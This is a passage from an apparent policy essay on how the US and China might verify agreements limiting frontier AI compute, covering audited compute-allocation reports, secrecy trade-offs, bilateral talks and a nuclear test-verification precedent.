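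Any limit short of closure depends on knowing what all the chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could otherwise obey the rule on its monitored machines and break it on the rest. He proposes starting with regular reports, checked by outside auditors, on how companies divide their computation between research and customers. These reports would be useful inside one country even if no treaty followed.

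The proposals disagree most about secrecy. Amodo proposes that states agree on a short list of claims to check, while keeping model weights, training data and customer data hidden, much like managed access in a chemical plant. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains "Plan A", a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would open all their AI research to each other. Openness would help both sides notice dangerous work that treaty negotiators had not thought to ban. But it would also give better methods to anyone with a hidden data centre, so it would be safest after the states had accounted for nearly all the chips.

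The American and Chinese governments have barely begun talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls a planned dialogue on the subject one of the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and warns that disputes over access and verification could derail it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published by American and Chinese researchers in November, describes verification methods at different stages of development and calls for more testing.

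In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, to compare their instruments before relying on them. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect two years later, 16 years after it was signed. The United States and China could similarly each let the other's engineers attach sensors to one unimportant data centre and try to detect a violation staged by agreement. Neither side would have to reveal a frontier model.
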